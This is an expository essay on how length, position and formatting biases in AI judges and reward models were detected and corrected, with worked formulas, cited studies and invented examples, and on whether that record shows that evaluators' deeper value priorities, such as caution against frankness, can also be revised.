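# What the correction of length and position bias in AI judges shows about revising their value priorities

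## AI judges, value priorities and the argument at issue

An AI judge is a language model that a developer prompts to score a response from another AI system, or to pick the better of two. A reward model does a similar job, but it learns from preference data (records of which of two responses someone preferred) to give new responses a numerical score. The word "evaluator" covers both. Developers rely on evaluators because human grading is slow and expensive, and because no exact rule that a program could check captures much of what they want from an answer, such as tact or good sense.

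Some AI judges pick the longer of two answers, or the one that comes first in the prompt, when the content gives no reason to. Researchers found these two biases with simple tests, and developers reduced them within a few years. The dispute is over how strongly this record supports the claim that judges' deeper value priorities can also be corrected. It is not obvious that a priority such as how much caution counts against frankness would be as easy to correct.

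### One comparison and where it goes

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that a scan has found pancreatic cancer that has spread to his liver, and asks how long he is likely to live. In answer A, the chatbot tells him that most people with this diagnosis die within a year, that chemotherapy can add some months, and that his general health affects the estimate. In answer B, it tells him that cases vary widely, that averages can mislead, and that his oncologist, who has seen the scans, can give him a much better estimate. It then offers to help him prepare for the appointment. The two answers are equally long, and neither contains a false statement.

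An AI judge receives the question, both answers and a page of instructions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reprints an influential set of instructions from MT-Bench, a 2023 test of chatbots. They tell the model to act as an impartial judge, to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to ignore the order and length of the answers. The judge writes a short explanation and ends with a letter that stands for A, B or a tie. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) still used a pairwise prompt in the MT-Bench style for all the judges it added to existing benchmarks. The instructions Lambert reprints have a line each on order and length but none on how to weigh a patient's wish to know against the risk of frightening or misleading him, so that weighting has to come from the model.

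If the judge picks B, a developer can store the verdict as a row of preference data, with B as the chosen response and A as the rejected one. The developer can then train other models on many thousands of such rows. Lambert reports that many people began to use AI judges to create preference data as well as to evaluate finished systems.

Evaluators also directly influence training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model being trained, called the policy model, writes an answer, a reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. An AI judge can replace the reward model. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), a method for training medical chatbots, a judge checks several answers to the same health question against a set of criteria, and the combined result becomes the reward. If the judge regularly gives higher scores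 to answers like B, the chatbot will learn to write answers like B.

Benchmarks such as AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard also use an AI judge's verdicts to rank chatbots. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) describes set-ups with a single judge as common in public leaderboards and internal evaluations.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Most reward models rest on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) gives it for two responses to one prompt, and a little algebra turns it into the shorter form on the right:

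$$P(B \succ A \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_B}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_B - r_A)$$

Here x is the prompt, A and B are the two responses, and r_A and r_B are the scores the reward model gives them, with r_B short for r(x, B). The left-hand side is the probability that whoever compares the two responses prefers B. Raising the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of a score always gives a positive number, so the fraction lies between 0 and 1, as a probability must. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

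If answer B scores 2 and answer A scores 1, the formula predicts that B wins about 73% of the time. Scores of 7 and 6 give the same 73%, because only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores give 50%. Developers train the model on pairs from the preference data, each with a chosen response y_c and a rejected response y_r, by adjusting the parameters to minimize the average of −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)). This raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's.

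This formula reduces a disagreement about values to a single score gap. If ten people compare the two cancer answers and seven prefer B, the gap that best fits that pair alone is ln(7/3), or about 0.85, a moderate preference for B. We can't tell from this number whether the other three people were careless or had a different view of what a dying man should hear. The formula assumes that a single number settles every preference and that it makes no difference which annotator supplied a label. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists these assumptions and notes that real data often violate them.

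### Surface bias and value priority

The cancer answers can illustrate both surface bias and value priorities. Suppose answer A is padded with a paragraph that repeats its own points. If the judge then switches from B to A, the added length changed the verdict, not the medical content. This is a surface bias, a tendency to score by a measurable feature, such as length or order, that should not affect the verdict when the content is equal. Without the padding, the judge's choice depends largely on a value priority, the weight that an evaluator gives to one value (here caution) when it conflicts with another (frankness).

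A toy version of the score makes the contrast plainer. Suppose a reward model simply added up the qualities of an answer:

$$r = w_a \cdot \text{accuracy} + w_l \cdot \text{length} + w_f \cdot \text{frankness} + w_c \cdot \text{caution}$$

Real reward models have no such labelled weights, only a very large number of parameters that jointly produce the score, which is part of the difficulty. In the toy version, a surface bias is a nonzero weight w_l that should be zero, while a value priority is the size of w_c relative to w_f. The definition of a good answer doesn't determine the proper ratio, and one ratio may not suit every patient. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) points out that when two values compete, the more important one does not necessarily give the best solution.

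AI judges still have surface biases. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) tested 50 judges on LLMBar, a benchmark built so that the worse answer in each pair looks better on the surface. After the researchers cancelled out the effect of answer order, the judges agreed with the human labels 45.6% of the time, less than the 50% expected by chance.

Differences in value priority also appear in working evaluators. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data. One started from Gemma, Google's family of open models, and the other from Llama, Meta's. The researchers had each reward model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as a reply to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Variations of "Love" scored highest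 with the Gemma-based model, and variations of "Freedom" with the Llama-based one. Across ten leading reward models, those built on Gemma had an average of five words about relationships among their ten highest-scoring words and none about individual achievement or independence; for those built on Llama, the averages were 3.67 and 2.33. One-word replies are very different from advice to a cancer patient, and the test does not show how either model would rank the two answers above. It does show that evaluators can differ in what they reward without anyone having chosen the difference.

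### Path dependence and value lock-in

A priority of this kind can persist after developers replace the evaluator it began in. They usually build a reward model from an existing language model, and an AI judge is itself a language model. So if one generation of evaluators trains a priority into chatbots, evaluators later built from those chatbots may have it too. How bad that would be depends on how hard the priority is to undo.

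Economists call the milder possibility path dependence. Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, defines this as economic outcomes depending on the path of previous outcomes, and not simply on current conditions. George Stephenson took the gauge of his railways from the coal tramways where he had learned his trade, and more than half of the world's routes still use it, although many engineers would now choose a broader one. Such early choices are sometimes reversed. North America had six gauges in wide use by the 1870s and moved quickly to a single standard once demand for traffic between regions grew. But Spain has kept its own gauge because conversion would cost an estimated five billion dollars.

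Value lock-in is a more severe condition, in which a set of values is so entrenched that later change is very unlikely. Definitions of it vary. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025), which concerns feedback between models and human beliefs, defines lock-in as irreversible entrenchment. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, defines it as a stricter form of path dependence, in which a past choice puts the alternatives out of reach. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), a Forethought essay on how long the effects of present choices could last, treats it as strong and predictable path dependence, with no sharp boundary between lock-in and path dependence in general. The essay also objects to definitions that require escape to be impossible, since they would exclude cases where people in power could change course but never do.

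That objection also applies to evaluators. A company could retrain a reward model, just as Spain could move its rails. Whether anyone will depends on whether the priority is revisable, meaning that people can detect it, judge that it needs to change, change it, and keep it changed, with no more money and effort than someone is willing to spend. A revisable priority that arose by accident is ordinary path dependence, though perhaps regrettable. A priority that is not revisable begins to look like lock-in if it has also spread through the evaluators used to train other AI systems.

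### The argument from the record

An optimist would expect a bad value priority in an AI judge to be corrected once somebody points it out, as happened with length bias and position bias. Those biases are real faults in systems that many developers depend on. Simple tests exposed them, such as swapping the two answers to see whether the verdict changes, and workable corrections followed soon after. A bad value priority would sit in the same kind of model, and the same developers could use the same prompts, data and training methods to correct it.

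This is a respectable induction. People who maintain complicated systems do judge how fixable the next fault will be from how the last ones went, and it would be strange to throw that information away. The objection to it is that the next faults may be of another kind. Set out in full, the counterargument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The biases that developers fixed had measurable features and an agreed right answer.
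2. Value priorities often lack an agreed right answer.
3. Value priorities are harder to change.
4. So the rate of success with surface biases overstates how correctable value priorities are.

The first premise is a claim about history, and it fits position bias better than length bias. Nobody thinks an answer is better because it comes first, but a longer answer is sometimes better because of what the extra words contain. The judge instructions that Lambert reprints are in tension on this point, since they include directions to disregard length and, a few lines earlier, to give credit for level of detail.

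The second premise includes the word "often" because some priorities are plainly wrong. Hardly anyone would defend an evaluator that preferred a vague, soothing answer to one telling a person with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance. The premise covers cases like the cancer prognosis, where informed and decent people would pick different answers even after discussion.

The second and third premises are distinct, since either can be true without the other. Doctors might never agree on how frank a chatbot should be, even if a developer could reverse a judge's preference by adding one sentence to its prompt. The priority would then be easy to change, but nobody could show what it should be. Conversely, everybody might agree on the target while a reward model keeps returning towards its old scores however much new data it gets. Judges and reward models may well differ in how easily their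 priorities can be revised, since a developer can rewrite a judge's instructions in minutes, whereas a reward model's priorities are in its parameters.

The conclusion is comparative, so someone can accept it and still think most bad priorities are correctable. Its importance depends on how much more often developers can fix surface biases than bad priorities. If they fix nine in ten surface biases and would fix eight in ten bad priorities, the record on surface biases overstates how correctable bad priorities are, but only slightly. The conclusion would matter much more if they would fix only two in ten bad priorities.

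### Four steps of revision

"Correctable" covers several achievements. Revising an evaluator's priority takes four steps, and if any one fails, the old priority remains or can return.

Someone has to detect the AI judge's priority. For length, this means counting words and comparing verdicts. Detecting a priority on caution requires first deciding what counts as a cautious answer, then finding pairs of answers that differ in caution and as little else as possible.

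People then have to agree on a target. For answer order, the target is that it has no effect on the judge's verdict. For the cancer question, the target might be more frankness, less frankness, or frankness only with patients who have asked for numbers. Someone must have the right to decide which.

The third step is to change the evaluator, through a new prompt, new training data or some other means, without making its other judgements worse. A correction that teaches a reward model to favour frank prognoses has not fully succeeded if the model also starts to reward bluntness towards the bereaved.

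Finally, the change has to last. Developers replace base models, retrain on new data and edit prompts, and any of these can unintentionally bring back the old priority.

Since every step depends on the ones before it, the chance of a full revision is a product:

$$P(\text{revised}) = P(\text{detect}) \times P(\text{agree} \mid \text{detect}) \times P(\text{change} \mid \text{agree}) \times P(\text{keep} \mid \text{change})$$

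Each factor after the first is the probability of success at that step, given success at all the earlier ones. With invented figures of 0.9 for every step, the product is about 0.66. If the chance of agreement is only 0.3 and the other figures stay the same, the product drops to about 0.22, even though the engineers are just as skilled as before.

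## How length and position bias are detected and corrected

Position bias is close to an ideal case for the four steps of revision. A developer can detect it by swapping the order of two answers, the target is not in dispute, and the usual correction works on any judge without retraining. Length bias is harder to detect and correct, and there is less agreement on the target.

### The swap test

Take 100 questions, each with one answer from model X and one from model Y. The developer runs the judge once with X's answer first and once with Y's answer first, and leaves the question, the instructions and both texts as they were. The judge replies with a letter that stands for a slot in the prompt, so the developer has to translate the letters back into X and Y before comparing the two runs. If the judge can't declare ties, each pair falls into one of four groups (the counts are invented):

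| Verdict with X first | Verdict with Y first | Result | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | X wins both times | 46 |
| B | A | Y wins both times | 30 |
| A | A | The answer shown first wins both times | 18 |
| B | B | The answer shown second wins both times | 6 |

The judge compares each of the 100 pairs in both orders. It picks the same answer both times on 76 pairs and switches on the other 24. For each of those 24, it found X better than Y and also Y better than X, which can't both be right. So we know without reading the answers that at least 24 of the 200 verdicts are wrong, although the test doesn't show which ones.

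Human labels are unnecessary here because an invariance takes their place as the reference standard. An invariance is a requirement that a verdict stay the same under a given change. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, state it for a judge that scores one answer at a time:

$$\mathbb{E}[s(T(x))] = \mathbb{E}[s(x)]$$

Here x is the prompt containing the question and the answer, s is the judge's score, T is a change that preserves the answer's facts and logic, and 𝔼 is the expected value, or long-run average. In the swap test, T exchanges the two answers and s is the chance that the judge picks X. Other tests use the same equation with a different T, such as a change to the author's stated social identity.

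A developer can summarize the table by its flip rate or by its average lean towards the first slot, and a judge with almost no average lean can still give many verdicts that depend on order. Here the flip rate is 24%, but the lean is much smaller. The first slot wins once in each of the 76 stable pairs and twice in each of the 18 pairs in the third row, which makes 112 wins in 200 verdicts, or 56%, only 6 points above an even split. If the 24 flips had split evenly, 12 and 12, the lean would have been zero and the flip rate would still have been 24%.

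Some flips are noise, since a model can give different answers to the same prompt. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark that measures whether rewording the instructions changes a judge's verdicts, checked for this by sending 25 judges identical prompts twice. Agreement between the two runs ranged from 63% to 100%, depending on the judge and the task. A careful swap test therefore also repeats one of the orders. Noise alone should favour each slot about equally often. In the invented example, it would produce a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6 only about 2% of the time.

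Swapping the order of two answers exposes unreliable verdicts, but a verdict that survives the swap may still be wrong. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) compared four judges with the reference answers in JudgeBench, a benchmark of pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. When the swap left the winner unchanged, the judges' verdicts matched the reference 60–69% of the time. When the winner changed, they matched 47–51% of the time, which is about chance.

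The standard correction is to keep a verdict if the judge picks the same winner in both orders and record a tie if it doesn't. In the example, this gives 76 decisions and 24 ties, at twice the price. A benchmark can also assign the order at random, as AlpacaEval does. This adds no cost and evens out the bias over many questions, but any single verdict may still depend on the order. Neither method changes the judge itself, so the bias returns if another developer runs the same model in a single order.

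### Padding and truncation

Swapping the order of two answers doesn't change their content, but lengthening an answer may improve it. Annotators chose the longer answer in roughly 70% of usable comparisons in the human votes from which *JudgeSense* drew its preference questions. A judge that often picks longer answers may be biased toward length, or it may be responding to the same merits as the annotators. To tell which, researchers build pairs of answers in which they control what the extra words contain.

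One kind of pair sets an answer against a padded copy. *BabelJudge* (2026) appends sentences that the answer already contains, so the copy is longer and strictly worse. The other kind sets a complete answer against a truncated copy that has lost its final sentences, so the longer answer is the better one. Four imaginary judges show why a developer needs both:

| Judge | Padded pair | Truncated pair |
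|---|---|---|
| Cares only about content | Tie, or prefers the original | Prefers the complete answer |
| Always prefers the longer answer | Prefers the padded copy | Prefers the complete answer |
| Always prefers the shorter answer | Prefers the original | Prefers the truncated copy |
| Ignores both length and content | No pattern | No pattern |

A judge that rewards length would do just as well on truncated pairs as one that rewards completeness, so a test for length bias also needs padded pairs. Padded pairs aren't enough by themselves, because a judge that dislikes long answers could do well on them without recognizing filler.

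Unlike the swap test, the padded pairs assume that the added words are worthless. This is hard to deny for repeated sentences, but few real answers repeat themselves so crudely. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) used more natural padding, telling a language model to elaborate on 50 short answers without adding new facts. The average length rose from 64 words to 178. Soumik counts a tie as the correct verdict on these pairs, though a beginner might well find the elaboration useful. Sixteen of the 50 "expanded" answers came out shorter than the originals, so Soumik bases the length scores on which answer was actually longer.

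### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

Constructed pairs of answers can reveal a judge's preference for length, but a leaderboard ranks chatbots on ordinary answers, where length and quality vary together. AlpacaEval was the best-known leaderboard with this problem. A chatbot answers 805 instructions, and GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo. The chatbot's win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers its answer.

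AlpacaEval's developers at first did not correct for length, because they had found a similar bias in human annotators. Once the benchmark became a public leaderboard, chatbots could exploit the AI judge's preference for longer answers much further than they could a human's. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the baseline model's win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to give as much detail as possible.

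Their correction starts with a regression that predicts the judge's verdicts from three things:

$$P(m \text{ wins}) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\,\tanh\Big(\frac{\text{len}(z_m) - \text{len}(z_b)}{\text{sd}}\Big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

The logistic function σ is the one in the Bradley-Terry model. The chatbot m and the baseline b give answers z_m and z_b to instruction x. The model term measures how much better or worse the chatbot is overall, and the instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. The length term divides the difference in length by its standard deviation (sd) across the instructions, then uses tanh to squeeze the result into the range from −1 to 1, so that each further paragraph counts for less. The coefficient φ measures how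 strongly length affects the judge's verdicts on this chatbot.

The corrected win rate is the regression's prediction for a world in which the two answers were equally long. The difference in length is then zero, tanh(0) is zero, and the whole length term drops out:

$$\text{winrate}^{LC} = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big)\big]$$

As an invented example, suppose a chatbot's model term is −0.4, φ is 0.8, the instruction term is zero, and its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is 0.8 × tanh(1), or about 0.61, so the predicted chance of a win is σ(0.21), or about 55%. Without the length term, it is σ(−0.4), or about 40%. The longer answer made the chatbot seem slightly better than the baseline when it was clearly worse.

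After the correction, the baseline model's win rate on the real leaderboard ranged from 41.9% with the concise instructions to 51.6% with the detailed ones, a far narrower range than before. An older version of GPT-4 that gave short answers rose 20 places. The correction also brought AlpacaEval's ranking closer to that of Chatbot Arena, where people chat with two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings rose from 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 means the order is identical.

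That last result is somewhat uncertain. It is based on the 38 models that appeared on both leaderboards, and the p-value for the improvement was 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Dubois and colleagues also call Chatbot Arena a silver standard, because its voters may reward surface features too. The narrower range is better evidence that the correction works.

The method has weaknesses. Someone could cheat by cutting most of a model's answers to a few characters, so that the regression attributes their failure to length. When Dubois and colleagues tried this with GPT-4's answers, the win rate rose from 3.7% to 25.9%, and a penalty on large values of φ brought it down to 12.2%. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, point out a more basic limit. If a model's answers are always longer than the baseline's, the data contain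 no evidence of how it performs at equal length, and the corrected figure is a guess. They suspect this happened to one of their own models. After training, its answers were 1,883 characters longer on average, and its gain on the corrected AlpacaEval looked too large compared with its gain on a benchmark with known answers.

The regression adjusts the leaderboard scores but does not change the judge. GPT-4 Turbo favored long answers as much after April 2024 as before, and a chatbot trained on its raw verdicts would still have learned to write needlessly long answers. Reward models need a correction of their own.

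### Five judges and nine strategies

Soumik's study, published in April 2026 from tests run a year earlier, helps show how much of the problem remained. It covers five judges: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.3-70B. Soumik compared nine strategies, including a plain prompt as the baseline. The others included swapping the order of the answers, scoring against a rubric, reasoning step by step before the verdict, taking a majority vote, and combining the swap, rubric and reasoning.

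Soumik built 375 controlled pairs to measure each bias separately. They include the 50 padded pairs, 25 truncated pairs, 50 pairs of identical answers, and 100 pairs with the same content in plain prose and in markdown, the notation that produces headings, bullet points and bold type. The remaining 150 test whether judges favour answers from particular models. An unbiased judge should call a tie on all but the truncated pairs. The bias score is the share of verdicts for one kind of answer minus the share for the other, so it runs from −1 to +1. A length score of +0.44, for example, means that the longer answer won 22 more of the 50 pairs than the shorter one.

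Position bias was at most 0.04 in all five judges. The other scores were larger and varied a good deal:

| Judge | Length, plain prompt | Length, step-by-step reasoning | Length, combined strategy | Markdown, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | +0.72 |
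| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | +0.68 |

With the plain prompt, the judges chose the complete answer on 88–100% of the truncated pairs, so all five could recognize completeness. Three of them also favored longer answers for their length alone. These estimates are rough because they come from only fifty pairs, and Claude's −0.12 is a margin of six pairs.

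No strategy reduced length bias in every model. Step-by-step reasoning moved four of the five judges towards longer answers and did not change Gemini 2.5 Pro. Yet the same prompt lowered Claude's markdown score from 0.68 to 0.49 and raised its agreement with human labels on 400 MT-Bench comparisons from 58.0% to 65.2%. The combined strategy raised that agreement to 69.5%. A developer who looked only at agreement with humans would have judged both strategies successful and missed the shift towards longer answers.

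Even the swap rule, which records a tie when a judge's verdict changes with the order of the answers, can make a judge less accurate. On LLMBar, the benchmark whose worse answers look better on the surface, it cut GPT-4o's agreement with the correct labels from 73.4% to 62.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 83.5% to 76.0%. Every LLMBar pair has a better answer, so each time the rule turned a disagreement into a tie, it discarded a correct verdict from one of the two orders. On MT-Bench, where humans labeled 24% of the sample as ties, the rule helped or made little difference.

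### Position bias after 2025

Soumik calls position bias negligible based on a figure of 0.04, which was measured on pairs of identical answers. A judge that notices the answers are identical can declare a tie, but real pairs are harder to judge. On the MT-Bench sample, GPT-4o gave 14 ties with the plain prompt and 83 under the swap rule, which presents each pair in both orders and counts conflicting verdicts as a tie. Most of the additional ties must be pairs on which its two verdicts disagreed, roughly one in six of all pairs in the sample.

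One apparent counterexample resulted from a flaw in the test. Soumik cites the first version of *JudgeSense*, which reported that eight of nine judges chose answer A almost every time. The benchmark's developers have since withdrawn that version because it always showed the correct answer first, so even a perfect judge would have chosen A every time. Swapping the answers was enough to reveal the flaw. In the rebuilt benchmark, every pair appears in both orders, and the median share of "A" verdicts is 51.8% on one task and 50.4% on the other.

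Newer and broader tests provide better evidence against Soumik's verdict. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) ran 21 judges on MT-Bench in both orders and measured how far the share of wins for the answer shown first was from 50%. The gap ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model. If there are no ties, Soumik's score is twice this gap, so Qwen's figure corresponds to about 0.38 on Soumik's scale. The researchers had predicted that three recent reasoning models would all stay below 0.05, but only one of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did.

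Some judges instead heavily favour the second slot. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports 795 pairs of text summaries on which Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same slot in both orders, and in 794 of them it chose the second. GPT-4o-mini also favoured the second slot in that study, by 273 pairs to 27, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) it chose the first-shown answer on 21 of 29 questions. The second sample is small, but the direction of the bias may depend on the task and the prompt as much as on the model. A developer who measured the bias once and subtracted it everywhere could therefore make things worse, whereas the swap rule works whichever slot a judge favours.

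Greater capability helps reduce position bias but doesn't guarantee its removal. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found a marked bias in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters and almost none in models that reason at length before answering, but it tested them on multiple-choice questions and questions about several documents, not on judging. In *Tampered ML* (2026), judges had to choose between an original research design and a copy with a planted flaw. Claude Opus 4.6 showed one of the clearest order effects in the study. When it chose correctly in only one of the two orders, its explanation for the correct choice identified the planted flaw 92% of the time, so the order affected its choice even when it was able to find the flaw.

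### How fast correction came

In May 2023, *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* reported position bias, finding that the order of answers could change which model won, and proposed three remedies. One was to make the judge write its explanation before its scores, so that the scores could draw on the reasoning. The MT-Bench paper also documented the bias that year. In 2024, Shi, Ma and colleagues tested 15 judges in over 150,000 evaluations in *Judging the Judges* (a different paper from Soumik's, despite the title). They separately measured how stable a judge was on repeated prompts, how often its verdicts stayed the same when the answers were swapped, and which position it favoured.

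Length bias took a little longer to correct. Researchers described it in AI judges in 2023, and a correction for AlpacaEval, a widely used leaderboard, appeared in April 2024, about a year later at most. By the spring of 2025, Soumik found almost no position bias on identical answers, but length bias was still substantial in three of the five judges tested.

It took little time to find a usable correction for position bias. Progress toward new judges that arrive without the bias has been much less impressive, since the Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 results date from October 2026, more than three years after the first remedies. Developers learned to cancel the bias with a procedure they can apply to each new model, which is valuable but also allowed them to leave the bias in the models.

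### Conditions for correction

The first of four conditions that made this possible is that position and length are measurable. A few lines of code can record which answer came first and count the words in each. *JudgeSense*'s rebuilt preference set balances length so that the longer answer wins exactly half the time.

People could also agree on what shouldn't affect a judge's verdict. Everyone agrees that the order of the answers shouldn't. Agreement on length was harder to reach because annotators, like AI judges, prefer longer answers. AlpacaEval's developers corrected for length only when chatbots began to benefit from the judge's preference. People could then accept a narrower principle, that a chatbot shouldn't rank higher just because someone told it to write more.

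The corrections cost little. Swapping doubles the number of judge calls, but with Gemini 2.5 Flash even Soumik's combined strategy costs about a tenth of a cent per comparison. The AlpacaEval regression used verdicts that the leaderboard had already stored. Detecting position bias may also come to take fewer judge calls, since *Will the Judge Flip?* predicts many flips from a judge's internal activations, without running the comparison in the second order.

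Developers can also check quickly whether a correction worked by rerunning the swapped pairs, or the concise and detailed prompts, and seeing whether the gap has narrowed. They don't have to wait for users to complain or for a panel of experts to meet.

Markdown bias satisfies three of these conditions easily. A program can count headings and bullet points, convert an answer to plain prose and rerun the judge, all at little cost. It is less clear that people agree formatting should not affect the score. Soumik had two people compare 30 of the markdown pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time, against 73–97% for four of the five judges, but they agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs. The judges' preference also depended on the subject. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored +1.00 on mathematics and +0.25 on creative writing, and Soumik allows that headings and lists may make technical answers easier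 to read. Markdown bias was the largest bias Soumik measured in four of the five judges, although researchers had paid it little attention. Its correct score is also the least obvious, so a developer who forced it to zero everywhere might remove a sensible preference along with the fault.

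## What a record of corrected biases can predict

The record includes position, length and markdown bias because somebody noticed them. A bias that nobody has noticed can't count as a failure there, however many verdicts it distorts. The success rate in the literature therefore covers only detected biases, but the optimist wants to apply it to value priorities, many of which may be hard to detect.

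### Selection

Suppose, as an invented example, that AI judges have 100 biases. Forty are easy to detect, so researchers find all of them, and developers fix 36. The other 60 are hard to detect. Researchers find ten of those, and developers fix three.

| | Biases | Detected | Fixed | Share of detected biases fixed | Share of all biases fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to detect | 40 | 40 | 36 | 90% | 90% |
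| Hard to detect | 60 | 10 | 3 | 30% | 5% |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 39 | 78% | 39% |

Someone who reads every paper on the subject will count 50 biases and 39 corrections, a success rate of 78%. The rate for all biases is half that, and for the hard ones it is 5%. Even if every paper were honest, the reader would greatly overestimate how often hard biases are corrected.

The share of biases in the literature that get fixed can fall even as developers fix more biases. If researchers found all 60 hard biases and developers still fixed 30% of the hard biases they knew about, developers would fix 18 of them instead of three. The share of all biases fixed would rise from 39% to 54%, but the share of those in the literature would fall from 78% to 54%.

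Researchers also choose which biases to correct within a single study. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) corrects five biases chosen in advance, including preferences for length, exclamation marks and bold text. A program can count all of these features, and the paper concedes it is unclear how well the method would work on other biases.

In *BiasScope*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) tried to go beyond such lists by automating the search. They began with seven known biases and had a second language model rewrite the worse answer in each pair to appeal to one of them. Whenever the judge chose the rewritten answer, it had to explain why, and the second model searched the explanations for new biases. Lai and colleagues then tested each candidate against JudgeBench's known correct answers and kept it only if it raised the judge's error rate. They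 found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven small open models. The count levelled off after a few rounds, which they took as a sign that the search was exhausting "the set of discoverable biases".

But the search could only find biases that lead to wrong answers on JudgeBench, which covers knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. A judge's preference for a gentle prognosis over a frank one would pass the filter only if it also made the judge worse at one of those subjects.

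*Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* applies similar reasoning to catastrophic risks from AI. It argues that people can probably fix the problems they can see and work on repeatedly, so most of the danger lies where that process fails. This division is rather sharp, since the process can also work slowly or partially, as it did for three of the hard biases in the example.

### The faults that show themselves first

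Software engineers have long had to predict future repairs from past ones. Littlewood (1981), in *Stochastic Reliability-Growth*, argued that some faults cause more failures than others, contrary to the assumption of some early reliability models, and that programmers tend to fix these faults first because they tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, illustrate the result with tests of a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Shima, Takada and colleagues found that failure rates don't always follow the gamma distribution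 that conventional models assume, but the basic argument requires only that the rates differ.

Littlewood's model fits AI judges imperfectly, and the mismatch is a reason for less optimism. In the model, the faults that escape detection longest are the ones that rarely cause trouble, so the faults that remain after long testing do little harm. A bad value priority could be hard to detect even if it is constantly active. A judge that gives caution too much weight might do so on every medical question it scores, and nobody would notice a wrong answer because the questions have no answer key.

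### How far the record should move belief

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence:

$$P(R \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid R)\,P(R)}{P(E \mid R)\,P(R) + P(E \mid \text{not } R)\,P(\text{not } R)}$$

Let R be the hypothesis that value priorities are revisable, and E the record of corrected surface biases. All the numbers here are invented. Someone undecided starts with P(R) = 0.5. If developers can revise priorities, they could almost certainly have corrected length and position bias too, so P(E | R) might be 0.95. If they can't revise priorities, they could still have swapped answers and counted words, so P(E | not R) might be 0.85. Then

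$$P(R \mid E) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.5}{0.95 \times 0.5 + 0.85 \times 0.5} \approx 0.53$$

An impressive record can be weak evidence if we would have expected it either way. Here, the record has moved this person from 50% to 53%. Someone who started at 20% would move to 22%, and someone who started at 80% would move to 82%.

The result depends heavily on the 0.85, as the same calculation shows with other values and a prior of 50%:

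| Probability of the record if priorities are not revisable | Probability that priorities are revisable, given the record |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 53% |
| 0.50 | 66% |
| 0.20 | 83% |
| 0.05 | 95% |

To get a figure like 83%, the optimist has to argue that if priorities were stuck, attempts to correct surface biases would usually have failed too. That could be true if both faced the same obstacle, such as evaluators absorbing all their preferences in early training and later training barely being able to shift them. Successfully training a reward model out of its preference for length would then be evidence against that obstacle. The swap rule's success would not be, because the rule works however rigid the judge is. The optimist should therefore put less weight on position bias, although it's the clearest success in the record, and more on cases where developers changed the evaluator itself.

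Further successes of the same sort don't help much either. If ten corrections each had a 0.95 probability of success under one hypothesis and 0.85 under the other, and were independent under either, ten successes would raise the probability of the first hypothesis from 50% to about 75%. But all ten may have succeeded for the same reason, that a program could measure the bias. Once we know that, we expect the other nine successes after seeing the first, so they add very little evidence.

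### Tools and habits that carry over

An optimist can accept all of this but object that it only counts the corrections, when the record also shows why they happened. Researchers look for faults in evaluators, publish what they find, and release tools and data that others reuse. These practices don't depend on the fault being about length or order. If they caused the corrections, they may work on value priorities too, and a bias that was hard to detect in 2023 may be easy to detect by now.

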